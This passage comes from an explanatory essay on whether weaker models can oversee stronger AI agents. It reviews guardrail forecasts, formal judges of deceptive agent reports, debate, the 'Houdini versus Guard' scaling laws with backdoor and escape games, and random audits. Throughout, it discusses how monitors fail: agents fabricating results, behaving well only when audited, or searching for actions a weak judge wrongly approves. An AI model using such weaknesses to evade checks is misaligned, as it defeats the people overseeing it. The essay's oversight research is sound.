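Even if the forecasts catch some risks, a better safety score doesn't prove that their content made the agent safer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the enforced check. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text. In another, they inverted the forecast, so that the guardrail treated predicted risks as safe and predicted safe actions as risky. They also replaced forecasts with real results by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table shows the scores for the Qwen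 agent on office work.

| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox runs | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted forecasts gave the highest safety score, probably because the world model predicts that most actions are safe. A guardrail that inverts its forecasts would then block most of what the agent tries to do, leaving it few chances to break rules. With Gemini as the agent, inversion produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

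This result makes it hard to learn anything from a safety score on its own. Any guardrail that blocks enough actions will look safe, whether or not it distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones. A guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random would be a useful comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guardrail's useful explanations with unrelated ones, they kept its original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could still block the same kinds of action. But the agent no longer received advice about what to change, which probably explains why it completed less of its work. For the Qwen agent, safety seems to have come from the blocking, while the explanations helped it complete its tasks.

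The sandbox runs are the most relevant evidence on how much accurate prediction can improve safety. A sandbox runs the action in a copy of the environment, so there is no prediction error about that action if the copy matches the real environment. The Qwen and GLM agents had about the same safety scores with sandbox results as with ordinary forecasts. Only Gemini clearly benefited, with its safety score rising from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score rising slightly. Inaccurate forecasts therefore seem not to be the only problem, since real results should otherwise have removed most of the remaining violations.

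Violations can remain because the sandbox tests one action at a time against whatever safety checks are available. For example, an agent might read a customer's file, which is allowed, and later include a detail from it in a message to someone who shouldn't have it. The sandbox would correctly show no harm from reading the file, and it would reveal the leak only if the check compared the message with what each recipient is allowed to know. Even an exact forecast of each step therefore doesn't set a limit on the harm done by the whole sequence. The scores don't show how many violations came from later decisions and how many from incomplete checks.

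A forecast can also identify a danger correctly and still lead to the wrong decision. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's forecast still included the live strip, but this time it rated the danger as manageable and put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action, which then failed the safety check.

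### When a text world model is reliable

How well language models predict consequences depends heavily on the environment and on their training data. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the next state in five text environments. It counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real response. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model that saw only three examples.

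| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

This is encouraging for weak surrogates, because a small model trained on one environment can predict it much better than a far more capable general model. Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since an exact match requires the right phrasing as well as the right facts, and the small model was trained on thousands of examples of both.

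The two nearly perfect scores also came from unusually favorable conditions. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards that the agent couldn't see. The server's small model had less information than the agent, because only the agent had listed the folder.

Small errors can build up over many steps, so Li and colleagues also had agents complete whole tasks inside the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' ordinary success rate. A ratio near 1 means plans made in the world model work about as well as plans made in the real environment. For the 7B model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where search results vary widely. When they started the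 simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

More data helped most in the open-ended environments. Accuracy in the first three environments leveled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. It kept improving up to about 70,000 runs in WebShop, which simulates shopping, and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench, which tests the use of software tools. Larger models also helped most in these two environments, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters could learn most of the rules of the simpler ones.

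The world model's reliability also depended on which agent was acting. In SciWorld, a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs had a ratio of only 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that tended to take actions GPT-4o wouldn't. Training instead on 1,000 runs from each of four agents raised this ratio to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75.

In this case, stronger agents were easier to simulate than weaker ones because they solved the tasks in much the same way as GPT-4o. That may not be true on a real server, where a more capable agent has many more ways to do something new. An agent is easier to simulate when its actions resemble those in the training data, and greater capability can increase or reduce that resemblance.

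### Predictors weaker than the agent

Most of these experiments did not use a weak predictor to guard a stronger agent. SafePred's best results came from Qwen3-Max, which is probably at least as capable as GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues normally used the same model as both agent and predictor. They also paired the Qwen agent with two other predictors, but didn't choose them for being weaker. These raised its safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen was its own predictor. Qian and colleagues' simulator for the agent tasks was an exact copy of the environment. Three other experiments tested the idea more directly.

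SafePred-8B is a smaller version of SafePred. Chen and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model on 1,575 forecasts and risk assessments by larger models. When it guarded the GPT-4o agent, violations on OS-Harm fell from 13 to 6 per 100 tasks.

But the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm. The paper's appendix describes setting aside 10% of the samples for validation, but doesn't mention keeping any tasks out of training for the final test. Chen and colleagues may therefore have tested SafePred-8B on tasks it was trained on. The result is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than it first appears.

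The same 8B model without this training may be a better test. All the predictors that Chen and colleagues tried allowed 8 violations or fewer, so the untrained model did too. But a fall from 13 to 8 in 100 tasks could easily be luck. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt, without a predictor, reduced violations to 5, but the agent then finished 16 tasks, compared with 23 with SafePred-8B.

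The agent completed 35 tasks with Qwen3-Max as its guard and 22 with no guard. One plausible reason is that SafePred returns advice on how to reach the goal as well as warnings, so Qwen3-Max was also helping the agent complete its tasks. A weak surrogate may be able to stop some bad actions without helping the agent much to find good ones.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they kept the test games separate from the training games. In WebShop, buying an item ends the game, so a mistaken purchase can't be undone. Before the agent bought an item, the small world model predicted whether the purchase would satisfy the customer's request. The agent bought the item only if the prediction was favorable, and otherwise kept shopping.

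GPT-5's success rate rose from 51% to 53% with up to two checks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with up to four. Weaker agents sometimes gained more. For example, GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks. The gains for the two strongest agents could be partly chance, because they were tested on at most 200 games. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced the gain for both, probably because repeated checking leads the agent into situations unlike those in the world model's training data.

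*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result. Its guard model, Vanguard, has 8 billion parameters and protects a 32-billion-parameter agent from the same model family, Qwen3. Vanguard first writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next and what will result, then uses it to decide whether the run is unsafe.

Xiong and colleagues trained Vanguard on about 75,000 examples from simulated agent runs, with labels from GPT-5.5. Half the training reward for each forecast came from matching what happened next, and half came from helping the guard reach the correct verdict. With either half alone, the agent completed only 35% to 39% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions, compared with 68% under the combined reward.

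The guard was tested on four existing benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe.

| Guard | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.6 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 32.3 |
| Vanguard | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

Even the untrained 8B model prevented more than half of the failures on every benchmark. Vanguard did better, especially on LPS-Bench, which tests planning where the harm may come much later. On AgentDojo, the agent completed as many ordinary tasks with Vanguard as without it, so the guard wasn't just blocking everything there.

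Excessive blocking could go undetected on the other three benchmarks, because Xiong and colleagues report only failures on them. A guard that stopped every run immediately would record zero failures, much like the inverted forecasts. This matters most for LPS-Bench, where the improvement is largest. Each result also comes from one training run and one evaluation.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the forecasts themselves helped. Across AgentDojo, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench, the average failure rate was 7.2% when the guard wrote a forecast before giving its verdict and 12.3% when the same guard skipped the forecast. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks without the forecasts. This is probably the best evidence that a small model's predictions can make a larger agent safer.

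Vanguard also needed most of a run to judge it well. When it was given only the first quarter, the average failure rate was 28%. On LPS-Bench the rate was 50%, which suggests that many of the delayed harms weren't yet visible in the agent's early steps.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues replaced Vanguard's forecasts with summaries of what the agent actually did next. No deployed guard could have this information, but the test estimates how much a better predictor would help. The average failure rate fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%. In the remaining failures, either the summary left out the important detail or the small model was given an accurate account of the harm and still didn't judge it unsafe.

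## How well do weaker models judge stronger ones?

Better forecasts won't be enough if the model reading them judges badly, as Vanguard sometimes did. But there is good reason to hope that weak models can judge well, because checking something is often much easier than producing it. Almost anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even if they could never have solved it.

Whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science, is about this gap between checking a solution and finding one. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes it intuitively as whether everything that is efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no. If they are right, a weak checker can quickly confirm solutions to some problems even though no fast method can always find them.

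### Proofs that carry their own evidence

Proof checkers take advantage of this gap. Proofs in the language Lean spell out every step in enough detail for a program to check. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, compares each step with a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It needs no information about how the prover found the proof or why the proof works.

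Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow, specialized work, but AI now does it. By September 2026, Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which "hardly caused a stir" (Computational Complexity, 2026). Lean's proof checker, a program far simpler than any language model, can therefore verify a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries.

Unlike a calibrated forecast, a checked proof comes with a guarantee for the individual case. The guarantee holds even if the prover is dishonest or tried many bad proofs first, because the kernel rejects bad proofs. Selecting among many attempts can't exploit the checker's errors unless the kernel has a bug.

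Checking a proof can be harder than producing one when there is no formal version. A mathematician writing in *Even more on AI and math* had an AI's ordinary written proof for a problem he couldn't solve when he was younger. He suspected the proof was correct, mostly from questioning the AI repeatedly, but thought it would be easier to prove the result himself than to work through it. By contrast, Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that an OpenAI proof in his own field was correct before he had digested it, partly because a formal version in Lean reportedly existed.

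Even a perfect checker only confirms the statement someone gave it. If the definitions in Lean don't match what mathematicians meant, the proof is valid but proves something else.

For an action to come with similar evidence, someone has to define the harm precisely, and the reviewer has to be able to check the relevant facts itself. Some actions meet both conditions. Suppose the server's agent proposes to delete a cache folder and lists every file in it, along with where to find an identical copy on another disk. The reviewer can scan the folder, compare each file with its copy, and confirm that the deletion won't destroy any unique data. It doesn't need to trust the agent or be as capable. But this check won't reveal whether a program will crash because it looks for the files in the old folder.

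It is usually much easier to confirm that an action is harmful than that it is harmless. One lost file shows that a command does damage, but showing that it does none requires ruling out every way it could. Mathematicians can rule out infinitely many cases at once because their definitions determine the cases, but nobody has such a definition of everything that could go wrong on a company's server.

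### Extracting facts and leaving the logic to a solver

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to bring some of a proof checker's reliability to judging AI agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if it books a flight, to start the hotel stay on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. A language model judging the whole booking at once might overlook the one-day mismatch.

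FormalJudge divides this task into smaller ones. A language model turns the user's request into separate rules and answers narrow questions about what the agent did. Ordinary code reads facts that are already structured, such as prices. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then combines the facts. The budget rule passes because 750 is less than 800, and the date rule fails because March 15 is before March 16. The system ignores the agent's explanations, so they can't change the verdict.

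Zhou and colleagues tested this on runs from seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the agents.

| Benchmark | Language model judging alone | FormalJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe tool use) | 53% to 72% | 72% to 84% |
| VitaBench (following users' constraints) | 59% to 74% | 64% to 82% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 61% to 71% | 90% to 97% |

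The next experiment used Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as both judges and agents. Each judge assessed 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs from each agent. The accuracy of ordinary language-model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agent to 62–71% on the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and it exceeded 90% even when the 7-billion-parameter model judged the 72-billion-parameter agent.

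This is an impressive result for a weak judge, but deception may be an unusually good case for the method. If an agent reports that it read a file and the log contains no such step, those two facts are enough to show that the report is false. The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, where it is harder to state everything that could make a run unsafe. On Deceivers, accuracy was fairly clearly lower on frontier agents than on the smaller Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but their results don't show it on the other two benchmarks. On VitaBench, for example, the ordinary judge was most accurate on Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-4o.

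The correct labels came from majority votes by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of much stronger language models. If an agent's deception fooled the panel, a judge that caught it would be marked wrong.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from formal logic. Another baseline let the language model write and run Python checks, which raised accuracy on Deceivers by about 9 or 10 points, compared with 24 to 31 for FormalJudge. Zhou and colleagues argue that code without proofs isn't rigorous enough, but Python can compare two dates correctly without a proof. FormalJudge's advantage may come mostly from asking narrow questions, and the Python baseline doesn't test this because it doesn't use the same extracted facts.

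Most of the remaining errors came from the language model, which sometimes left out a rule or misread a fact. These errors add up. If a verdict depends on 20 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, there is an 18% chance that the solver will reason correctly from at least one wrong fact.

### Letting stronger models argue

When nobody can reduce a question to simple facts, a weak judge might still learn from stronger models' arguments. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers. Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge only needs to understand the argument that exposes it.

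*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. These models are now very old. In some tasks, only the arguing models could read an article containing the answer, though a tool checked whether their quotations were real. In the others, the judge had the same information as the arguing models but was usually less capable.

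Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. However, debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037), gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no statistically significant one (p = 0.1), and made the weakest judge less accurate. On the tasks with articles, every judge did best when it read the article. So if a reviewer is unsure what a folder contains, showing the reviewer those contents is probably better than having two strong models argue about them.

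An agent that explains why its command is safe acts as a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for people deciding whether to accept a model's answer, and notes that human judges in earlier experiments often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Real agents choose what to argue for, so Kenton and colleagues separately examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

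A judge like that mostly reproduces the consultant's mistakes, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its classifier. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the first debater had chosen the wrong answer, but they also rejected somewhat more correct answers. That may be worthwhile when a wrong answer could wipe a disk.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A solver would have helped with these. It would have helped less with the 12 debates about general-knowledge questions, half of which had ambiguous questions.

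Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and their accuracy changed little when each debater wrote four arguments and used the most persuasive one. But nobody trained the models to win these debates, and their developers had already trained them to be honest. A model trained hard to persuade one judge might find weaknesses in that judge that a prompted model misses.

### Success as the gap grows

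These experiments cover only a few combinations of judge and debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the difference in capability. A model called the Guard tries to catch or stop another called the Houdini. Each model gets Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, for how well it plays each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

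1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play it, then rise with general capability, and level off once the model played perfectly. The results differed a lot between games.

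| Game | Effect of a more capable Houdini | Effect of a more capable Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia: find the hidden enemy among the players | Plays better | Plays better, with a larger gain |
| Debate: judge two opposing arguments | Little change | Judges better |
| Backdoor Code: find hidden sabotage in a program | Plays much better | Plays slightly better |
| Wargames: stop an AI's escape in a role-play | Little change | Plays better |

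Backdoor Code most resembles reviewing an agent's commands. Greater capability helps the attacker more than the Guard, which looks worrying, but the stronger models were mainly better at writing sabotage that worked. Once a backdoor worked, a more capable author was no more likely to get it past the Guard. Even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards barely half the time. The backdoors were simple enough that people could often spot them, so ones that are harder to spot might show a different pattern.

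Engels and colleagues then considered overseeing a strong model in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini in some game, both roles improve at the same rate as general capability, and the strong model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If the first Guard oversees the strong model directly, it succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three stages succeed 56% of the time, because the third stage adds another chance to fail.

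"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that, with the best number of stages, oversight across a 400-point Elo gap would succeed 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. A judge who guesses at random wins Debate half the time, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks. The estimates are extrapolated from curves fitted to the four games, not measured on a chain of models, and they assume that every successful stage produces an overseer people can trust.

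### When the student outdoes the teacher

A different line of research uses weak models as teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers. They then used its answers to new questions, mistakes included, to train a much larger model. They called the result weak-to-strong generalization when the large model became more accurate than its teacher. To measure how well this worked, they also trained the large model on correct answers and computed

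performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap.

The large models in these experiments, from the GPT-4 family, almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest teacher typically recovered about 25% of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, as reward models do, students usually recovered only about 10%.

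These results are encouraging for training, but they don't show that a weak model can predict what a strong one will do. The student improves by using what it learned in its original training, which the teacher may not know. In the example, out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the student correctly answers at least 15 that the teacher gets wrong. If the teacher predicted that the student would always agree with it, it would be wrong about those questions, and it would mark the student's correct answers as mistakes if it graded them.

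Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's also doesn't separate improvements from new errors, because the two disagree in both cases. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied an especially worrying kind of error, where the strong model is confidently wrong and its weak teacher is uncertain. They trained Llama models in four ways on two datasets of human preferences about harmless responses. They counted a strong model as confidently wrong if it scored the response people preferred below 0.25, and a weak model as uncertain if its score was between 0.25 and 0.75.

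Across the eight combinations, these cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's errors. Osooli and colleagues call them "blind-spot deception," though the measure uses only confidence scores and doesn't require intent to deceive. The highest share came from training both models with reinforcement learning, but the same method gave 7.3% on the other dataset, so the training method alone doesn't determine the risk. The share tended to be higher when the strong model's scores varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This variation could be a useful warning sign, but eight combinations are too few to rely on, and Osooli and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

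They also derive an upper limit on the strong model's error:

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error + disagreement between them

If the weak model's scores are off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two models' scores differ by 0.1, the strong model's scores are off by at most 0.3, where all three figures are root-mean-square averages over responses written by the weak model. A strong agent's actions can be quite different from those responses, and the error on them could be much larger.

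### Criticism without a verdict

A weak model might be more useful if it didn't have to decide whether the strong model was right. In Jin, Li and colleagues' *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak one criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model can help by pointing out a missing condition even if it can't solve the problem itself.

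On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved 40% of them on its own raised the strong model's first-attempt score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. The score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

A second try might have helped even without criticism, but the strong model working alone never got to revise its answer. One comparison gives a hint of how much the content of the criticism mattered. Where possible, Jin and colleagues picked a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it on all the strong model's answers to that question. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

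| Test | Strong model alone | With weak critic | With a harmful critique reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

Bad criticism erased the whole gain on science questions, but most of the gain on following instructions remained, which suggests that much of it came from the chance to revise. When only one of the 16 attempts is right, someone still has to judge which one. Jin and colleagues' training method has a similar problem, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, which the weak critic can't determine by itself.

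### Judging when there is no answer key

Strong models can also be poor judges when there is little to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and their scores differed by at least two points out of five.

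The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Two other frontier models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The highest of several scores is also likely to be partly luck, as with the optimizer's curse. If ten models all guessed at random, the best would score about 58% on average. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

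The researchers and Fable may both have been capable of better judgments. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The labels are also opinions about proposals, not results from carrying them out. Still, models that can write and check long proofs did poorly at predicting which research plan experts would favor, so skill at checking proofs evidently doesn't carry over automatically to judgments without a clear standard.

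### From ranking answers to limiting harm

Weak judges can often pick the better answer, especially when they can see the evidence directly or the decision depends on a few simple facts. But the better of two answers can still be very bad. For example, if two commands would both destroy the backups, a judge can correctly prefer the one that leaves the customer database intact.

Many of the tests also include a far higher share of bad cases than a real reviewer would see. In the FormalJudge experiment with Qwen models, half the runs were deceptive. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of dangerous commands and 95% of safe ones, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 commands, it would catch 95 dangerous ones, miss 5, and wrongly flag 4,995 safe ones. About 98% of its warnings would be false alarms, so the company using it would be tempted to make it less strict.

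Five misses is also only the expected number, and none of these studies measured how much damage missed cases could do. Even if a judge caught all 200 deceptive runs from one agent, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation.

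A miss rate measured in a test also stops applying when an agent can keep trying plans until one passes, as with the database upgrades. Kenton and colleagues tried a mild form of this selection by letting debaters pick the best of four arguments. But none of these experiments let a strong agent search at length for an action that a particular weak judge would wrongly approve.

FormalJudge examines what an agent has already done, whereas a guardrail has to decide beforehand. In the Paris example, the flight's arrival date appears in the booking system's response. A judge ruling before the purchase would need to get the date from a quote or a forecast, and if the forecast gave March 15, the solver would approve the booking.

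## What can be done when the surrogate cannot be trusted on a proposed action?

A guardrail can always refuse an action when the surrogate's forecast is doubtful, but refusals also block useful actions. Suppose the server's agent proposes 1,000 commands a day and the surrogate's forecasts are uncertain for 50 of them. If one of the 50 would destroy data and the rest are useful, refusing them all prevents one disaster but blocks 49 useful commands. Those 49 may be among the most valuable, because forecasts tend to be uncertain for new ideas, and new ideas are a large part of the reason to use a more capable agent.

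The company can also let the agent move only a short way at a time and check the result, or have someone inspect a random sample of the agent's chosen commands. Another option is to change the agent's training so that it learns only strategies whose benefits an overseer can foresee.

### Small steps and real results

An engineer who uses a surrogate to search for the best wing design can end up with one the surrogate is wrong about. Many engineers therefore limit how far each search can move from the current design, often choosing the limit by intuition. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) instead sets the limit with a rule from mathematical optimization. The trust region is the range of designs around the current one for which the engineer is prepared to rely on the surrogate.

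Each round starts with a surrogate that matches the full simulation at the current design, in both its output and its slope. (One way to get this match is to multiply a cheap simulator's output by a correction factor that changes linearly around the current design.) The engineer finds the surrogate's best design inside the region, runs the full simulation on it, and computes

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

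If the new design is better, the engineer adopts it, and otherwise keeps the current one. Typically, the engineer shrinks the region if the ratio is below 0.10, widens it if the ratio is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose a wing has one adjustable dimension, x, and its true drag is 100 − 12x + x³. The engineer doesn't know this formula, but can find the drag and its slope at any x with a slow simulation. The surrogate is a straight line that matches the true drag and slope at the current design. The search starts at x = 0 with a region that extends 1 in each direction, and the engineer doubles or halves that distance as needed.

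| Round | Proposed move | Predicted fall in drag | Actual fall in drag | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | Accept, widen the reach to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 18 | −2 | −0.11 | Reject, shrink the reach to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | Accept, keep the reach at 1 |

In round 2 the surrogate predicted a large improvement but the drag rose, so the engineer stayed at x = 1 and tried a shorter step. After round 3 the drag was 84, the lowest possible for any positive x.

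Alexandrov and colleagues show that if the true function is smooth and the surrogates aren't too sharply curved, the slope at successive designs approaches zero wherever the search starts. In practice this usually means the search settles on a design that no small change improves. The result is strong because it requires very little of the surrogate away from the current design, but it doesn't limit how bad a rejected step can be. In wing design, a rejected step wastes only a slow simulation. A command, however, has already run by the time the method rejects it, so the method suits commands whose results the company can measure quickly and undo.

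The ratio also measures only improvement, so a command that frees exactly as many gigabytes as predicted gets a perfect ratio of 1 even if it also deletes the backups. The 1998 framework covers only problems without constraints, but Alexandrov's *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* later extended it to general nonlinear problems.

A company could apply the same idea by letting the agent clean up one folder, comparing the freed space and any missing files with the forecast, and then allowing ten folders and later a hundred. This limits how much a command can affect, whereas a likelihood-ratio cap limits how much more probable the command can become. The convergence proof doesn't carry over because it relies on the surrogate becoming accurate as steps get shorter, which doesn't hold for shell commands. The company therefore has to limit the possible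 damage directly, for example by giving the agent access to only one folder.

The method's main drawback is the time it takes, because every round needs a real result. When the ratio is poor, an engineer can also switch to a more accurate surrogate instead of taking shorter steps. The method also misses improvements that require a large step, so it can stop at a good design when a much better one lies beyond a range of worse ones. For example, moving a database to a new machine requires a large step, because a half-moved database is worse than either the old arrangement or the new one.

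### Auditing the commands the agent chose

When a command has no small version, the company can check it with a labor-intensive method, such as having an engineer run it on a full copy of the server and inspect the result. Checking every command this way would make the surrogate unnecessary, but checking a random sample can limit the failure rate.

Suppose the company randomly samples 300 commands that the agent chose and the guardrail approved, and all 300 turn out to be harmless. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, by which the upper limit on an event's probability is about 3/n if it has occurred in none of n cases and n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication.

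The rule follows from the probability that every check comes back clean. If a fraction p of the chosen commands do damage, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ for n random checks. For p = 1% and n = 300 it is 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher p. One failure among the 300 raises the upper limit on p to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

This limit holds however good the surrogate is and whatever the agent knows, but only if the sample comes from the agent's own choices. Suppose one ordinary command in 10,000 destroys data. A test of 300 ordinary commands would then find no harmful ones 97% of the time. But if the agent is 1,000 times as likely to choose any given harmful command as any given harmless one, about 9% of the commands it chooses destroy data. A sample of 300 chosen commands would then contain about 27 harmful ones, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in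 a trillion.

The agent must not be able to tell which commands the company will check, or it could behave well on just those. The safest procedure is to draw the sample after the agent has committed to its commands. The check must also be able to detect the harm, and running the commands on a copy of the server without the attached backup disk would miss it.

The company must also count every check. Suppose it stops after a failure, starts a new batch, and reports only the first batch of 300 with no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, each batch has a 4.9% chance of having no failures, so ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one such batch. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the company is selecting its luckiest audit.

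The 1% figure no longer applies once the agent's behavior changes, which could happen with a new model version, different instructions or a new kind of task. Even fixing a fault that the audit found changes the policy, so the earlier checks don't describe the agent in use. If the company can show that no action has become more than three times as likely, the 1% limit becomes a 3% limit. Otherwise it has to start counting again. An agent could also change its behavior once an audit ends, which is a reason to keep sampling as long as the agent is running.

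Auditing gives up almost no useful work because nearly every command still runs, but it takes labor and leaves some risk. If each check takes ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours. For an agent that runs 10,000 commands a month, a 1% limit still allows 100 harmful ones. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean checks, or 5,000 hours. Auditing is much better at detecting moderately common failures than at ruling out rare disasters.

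### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Changing how the agent learns can make it less likely to choose harmful actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

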